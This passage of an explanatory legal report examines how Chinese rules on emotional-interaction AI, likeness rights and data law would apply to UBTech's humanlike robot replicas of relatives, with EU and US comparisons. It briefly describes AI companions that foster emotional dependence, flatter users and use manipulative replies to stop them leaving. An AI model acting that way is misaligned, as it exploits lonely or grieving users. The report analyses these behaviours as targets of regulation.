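| Personal Information Protection Law | Personal data | In force since November 2021 |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | Online services that generate or alter faces, voices and other content | In force since January 2023 |
| AI ethics review measures | Ethical review of AI research and development | In force since April 2026 |
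| Interim Measures | Human-like AI services that offer continuing emotional interaction | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| Supreme People's Court opinion on AI disputes | Guidance for judges | Issued in September 2026 |
| Digital virtual human measures | Human-like figures on screens | Draft |

The Interim Measures are the rules most relevant to what a replica says in conversation. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. They took effect two weeks after the U1's launch and two months before the first planned deliveries. Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that the regulator welcomed such services in childcare and companionship for older people, but worried about harm to minors, risks to health and safety, and deeper ethical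 problems.

### Does a robot's conversation count?

The Interim Measures apply to services that use AI to simulate a human's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service, work assistants or teaching tools that involve no such interaction. The measures therefore probably apply to a U1 in a widow's living room but not to one that greets buyers in a car showroom.

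The text does not mention robots. The December 2025 draft covered "products or services", but the final version covers only services, so UBTech could argue that it sells a machine. That argument would be weak because the U1's conversation depends on software that the company supplies and probably runs partly on its own servers, and its phone app is plainly a service. A robot that worked entirely offline, with no account or updates, would be a harder case.

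Giving the replicas away would not exempt UBTech from the Interim Measures, which also cover free services. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, suggests that research and internal use are likely to be exempt because the provider isn't offering anything to the public. UBTech could try to describe its programme for a hundred families as a research trial, but it announced the programme as a charitable donation.

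*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), by two legal scholars at Xiamen University, proposes putting "products" back into the definition and listing simulated relatives as an example, which would settle the question. It also criticises the CAC for leaving "emotional interaction" and "provider" undefined. If UBTech uses another company's language model, it is unclear which duties that company has.

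段, 王 and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that a care robot with a realistic face can fall under several sets of rules at once. They think companion robots may need an outside expert review under the AI ethics measures because such robots can strongly affect people's emotions. They doubt that a body necessarily makes emotional dependence worse, and are more concerned about realistic robots that look like a specific person, which is what UBTech proposes to donate.

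### Dependence and the right to leave

Article 8 of the Interim Measures forbids providers to pander to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. Article 10 forbids providers to make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Neither article sets a threshold. A widow who talks to a copy of her husband every evening might be dependent on it or just have nobody else to talk to at that hour.

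In an interview for Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), governance researcher Xin Yanyan says a chatbot that always accommodates its users can harm them. They lose the friction and correction of real relationships, and those who are already lonely can become more extreme. The same argument applies to a replica unless it disagrees with its owner as often as the real person did.

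Article 18 requires providers to make clear that the user is dealing with AI, and to remind users again if they show signs of excessive dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also tell users to watch the time. Latham & Watkins lists this two-hour reminder among the duties toward dependent users, but the article applies it to everyone. The Interim Measures do not define continuous use for a robot like the U1 Pro, which is harder to time than an app session because it can sit plugged in all day, turning its head and speaking now and then. The robot might also have to speak the reminder itself, in the voice of the person it replicates.

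A user can end the service by voice, keyword or on screen, and Article 19 forbids the provider to obstruct this by prolonging the exchange. The manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps would probably be illegal in a U1. It would also be risky for UBTech if a replica of a user's mother replied "You're leaving already?" because the real mother always did, at least after a clear request to stop. It is less clear whether "I'm off to bed" counts as such a request.

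Providers must collect an emergency contact when a user registers. If the user's life appears to be in danger, the provider must intervene and call the contact. UBTech has promised psychological support with its donated robots, and Article 31 requires any provider that offers health services to follow the health authorities' rules too.

董 and 汪 object that the special protections depend entirely on age. A 45-year-old mother with severe grief gets the ordinary adult safeguards, while a contented man of 65 gets extra warnings. They want providers to assess users' mental state before offering highly immersive features. They would also require providers to get a contact person's agreement before offering companionship to someone with a mental health problem, yet they insist that the contact should not be a barrier to using the service. These two positions seem to conflict if the contact refuses.

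The Interim Measures give families little protection if UBTech discontinues the product. A provider that closes a service must give notice, in advance if possible, but does not have to keep a replica running or hand over its voice. Users can copy their chat history, but that would not let them keep talking to the replica.

Regulators can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Even the maximum is only slightly more than the launch price of one U1 Pro. Regulators can also order the provider to stop the service, which would hurt UBTech far more.

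### Simulated relatives

The CAC's first draft, from December 2025, would have stopped much of the donation plan. Article 13 would have banned services that simulated an older user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to that user. Chinese law defines older people as those aged 60 or over, so UBTech could not have given a 65-year-old a talking copy of a dead child or spouse. The ban made no exception for living relatives, so it would also have covered copies of grown children who had moved away.

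The public consultation ran until 25 January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The final text dropped the ban but tightened the rules for children.

| User | Simulated relative in the December draft | Simulated relative in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | Banned | Allowed, with guidance and prominent risk warnings |
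| Under 18 | Allowed with a guardian's explicit consent | Banned |
| Any other adult | No specific ban | No specific ban |

The regulator does not appear to have explained why it dropped the ban for older people. One reason may be that the ban was hard to reconcile with Article 6, which encouraged companionship services for older people in both versions. The duties on dependence still apply when the users are a bereaved couple, and they may be harder to meet with a copy of the couple's only child than with an invented companion.

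Article 14 prohibits "virtual family members" and virtual partners for minors, even with a parent's consent. Children who live apart from a parent are the first group on UBTech's English list of recipients. The most natural reading is that they would get a robot parent, which the company cannot lawfully give them. UBTech published the list on 30 June, more than eleven weeks after the CAC published the final rules. The company may have overlooked the ban, or it may intend something else for these children.

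Giving the robot to a grandmother would not fully solve the problem, because providers have to identify users who are minors and switch the service to a restricted mode. When a child used the robot, the software could stop speaking as the child's mother, but the robot would still have the mother's face.

### The draft rules for digital virtual humans

The CAC published a separate draft on "digital virtual humans" on 3 April 2026. *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (Ma, 2026) translates the definition as a virtual digital image that "exists in a non-physical world". A silicone robot doesn't fit that description, but the digital version of a replica in UBTech's phone app might if it appears as a humanlike figure and not just as text.

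These draft rules would come closer to addressing copies of the dead than the Interim Measures do. *数字虚拟人治理有了可行性前瞻性方案* (王美莹, 2026), a Guangming Daily report, describes a clause on "resurrection" requiring the provider to respect what the dead person wanted while alive and not to harm the lawful rights of close relatives. For the living, the draft requires separate consent to use a face or voice in building a digital human. *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) also reports a ban on digital humans with the identifiable traits of a specific person who has not consented.

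If the definition stays as it is, UBTech could face a strict rule for a phone app that imitates a dead mother and a vaguer rule for a robot that does the same, even though the robot is more intrusive for relatives who share the house. The CAC could remove this difference by extending the clause on resurrection to physical machines.

Other clauses would be awkward to apply to a physical robot even if the CAC did extend them. 黄春林, in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, explains that the area showing the figure must display a conspicuous "digital human" label throughout. A phone can show this as a line of text, but a replica might have to wear a badge, which would at least help visitors tell it from a person.

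The draft has not become law. The consultation closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists the responses as still under consideration. On 5 August, *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (陈兵, 2026) urged the government to adopt the rules soon, and no final version has been reported since.

### Likeness, voice and data after death

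Under the Civil Code, people's rights end when they die, including the right to their own likeness. Article 994 protects the dead indirectly by letting their spouse, children and parents sue if somebody violates their name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. Other close relatives can sue only if there is no surviving spouse, child or parent. The list of protected interests is open-ended, and Article 1023 applies the rules on likeness to voices, so a court would probably let relatives sue over a cloned voice too.

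In an article on AI "resurrection" in China, Cheng highlights the right of close relatives to seek remedies when someone uses a dead person's likeness without consent. China's Civil Code leaves open whose consent would be enough. A living person can authorise a portrait under Article 1019, but Article 994 gives a dead person's family a right to sue without clearly letting any of them authorise a copy on that person's behalf.

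The Supreme People's Court's opinion should make judges more willing to hear such cases. People's Daily reports that the opinion requires courts to protect the personality interests of the dead when they deal with AI "resurrection". It also brings a faster remedy into AI disputes, the personality-rights injunction, which lets a court stop a violation before it happens. Under Article 997 of the Code, an applicant must show that an unlawful act is under way or imminent and that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair.

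Personal data fall under a different rule, Article 49 of the Personal Information Protection Law. It allows close relatives to view, copy, correct and delete a dead person's data for their own lawful and legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise while alive. Someone who doesn't want a replica could therefore leave written instructions about their messages and recordings. These might not stop a relative who already has copies, but they would make it much harder to claim that the person would not have objected.

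Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a provider that lets users edit faces or voices must prompt them to notify anyone whose face or voice they edit and obtain that person's separate consent. Someone who has died can't consent, and the Provisions do not name a relative who could do so instead.

Officially recognised martyrs have additional protection. A 2018 law bars companies from using their names and likenesses in trademarks and advertisements, and the draft on digital humans would forbid all commercial use of their images. UBTech could give a martyr's family a replica privately, but it should not use the robot in publicity. The robot's conversation is also a risk, because the Interim Measures ban "historical nihilism", a term Chinese authorities use for accounts that depart from the official version of history. A replica that made up an unheroic account of the martyr's death could get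 UBTech into serious trouble.

### A son, his sister and their dead mother

Suppose a man orders a U1 replica of his mother, who died last year and never mentioned robots. His father is also dead, and his sister objects.

The Interim Measures would not stop him, because he is an adult and the final text allows adults to have simulated relatives. UBTech would have to tell him that he was talking to AI, watch for signs of dependence and let him end a conversation at once. His sister would have no veto, because these duties protect the user.

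She would have to base her claim on the Civil Code. She and her brother have equal standing under Article 994, so she could sue even if he approved of the robot. Her objection alone would not make the robot unlawful, and she would have to persuade a judge that the copy violated their mother's likeness, voice or privacy.

The sister could argue that making someone's likeness normally requires permission and that nobody obtained their mother's. Her brother could reply that this would make every family's memorial portrait legally suspect, and that Article 994 protects the dead from abuse but doesn't forbid likenesses made out of affection. His argument is fairly strong for a silent figure that he keeps at home. It is weaker for a machine that speaks new sentences as their mother, and weaker still if UBTech shows it to customers. A judge could reasonably decide either way, and no reported Chinese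 judgment on a robot replica has settled the question.

The daughter has a stronger claim over her own information. The mother's phone contains messages the daughter wrote, perhaps about her health or her marriage, and the home videos include her face and voice. The law on personal information exempts individuals handling data for personal or family purposes, which helps her brother, but it does apply to UBTech. The company would need a lawful basis for using the daughter's data, and it would generally need her separate consent for sensitive data such as her medical history. She could insist that UBTech remove her data, but the company could still build the robot from her brother's own correspondence with their mother.

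Article 49 might not resolve the dispute over the mother's data, because the son and daughter are both close relatives and the article does not rank them. The son could ask a phone company or app for a copy while his sister asks the same company to delete everything.

If the sister learned of the order before delivery, she could apply for an injunction. Her best argument would be that she could not undo the experience of seeing her mother's face on a machine. If she found out only after the robot had been in her brother's flat for six months, she would find it harder to claim that the matter was urgent.

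If the mother had written "please don't let them make one of those things of me", the sister's case under the Civil Code would be much stronger, which could change the likely result. If the draft rules on digital humans took effect unchanged, they would directly support a complaint about an on-screen version of the replica, but not one about the robot. If the mother had agreed in writing to a talking robot, the sister's main remaining complaint would be about her own data. UBTech could avoid most of the uncertainty by refusing to build a replica until everyone with a right to sue under Article 994 had given signed consent.

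### If the mother is alive

If the mother is alive and works in another city, only she, not her son or daughter, can consent to the replica. UBTech would need her permission to use her likeness and voice, and her separate consent to process biometric data such as a face scan or voiceprint. She could withdraw that consent later. Her daughter's disapproval would have legal force only over the use of the daughter's own data.

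UBTech could not escape responsibility by saying that the son had uploaded the photographs. 何, 宋 and colleagues mention a similar case in *虚拟数字人系列之二*, which the Supreme People's Court selected as a model in 2022. Users of an "AI companion" app had created a character with a well-known man's name and picture. The court held the app's company liable as well, because it had designed the app to encourage users to build such characters.

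The mother's old recordings would not amount to permission either. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor after a company used her recordings to create an artificial voice. She had recorded audiobooks for a client, but that did not authorise anyone to clone her voice. Slightly altering the mother's face would not help UBTech much either. People's Daily describes a recent case in which an actor sued over a short drama with an AI-generated face that closely resembled the actor's own. The court rejected the excuse that the resemblance was a technical coincidence and ordered an apology and compensation.

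A mother's consent would be enough for a robot to simulate her for her adult son. If he were nine, Article 14 of the Interim Measures would prohibit the simulation even with her consent. She could probably still speak to him through the robot herself, as the operators of Hiroshi Ishiguro's android did, because AI would not be simulating her personality.

### Europe and the United States

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers only living people and leaves the data of the dead to member states. Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death, while France lets people leave binding instructions for their data. The son's order might therefore be legal in one country and illegal in another. For the living mother, the regulation applies throughout the Union, and UBTech would normally need her explicit consent to use her biometric data to identify her.

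The EU's AI Act does not address whether a family may make a replica of a dead relative. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It would be obvious to a son who lives with a replica of his mother, but perhaps not to a visitor who hears her voice from the next room. The U1's emotion recognition would probably also count as high-risk, which brings much heavier testing and documentation duties, but the EU this year postponed those duties until 2 December 2027. 段 and colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk too, and that Italy's data protection authority has fined Replika's developer 5 million euros.

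In the United States, protection of a dead person's likeness depends on the state. California protects it for 70 years after death and New York for 40, but mainly for performers or people whose identity had commercial value, so an ordinary mother usually wouldn't be covered. Tennessee protects everyone for at least ten years after death, and in 2024 it added voices to its law in response to AI cloning. All three laws deal mostly with commercial use, so they would restrict a company that sold copies of a dead singer far more than a family that made a copy for itself.

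*‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports on a Harvard panel that included Stacey Wales, whose family created an AI version of her late brother to deliver a statement in a US court. Laws against commercial exploitation offer little help to a relative who objects to this kind of use.

Some states instead regulate how AI companions talk with users. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that remember earlier conversations, raise emotional matters unprompted and sustain a personal dialogue. UBTech advertises much the same abilities for the U1. Providers must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. A similar California law, in force since January 2026, exempts simple voice assistants but not devices that sustain a relationship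 with the user.
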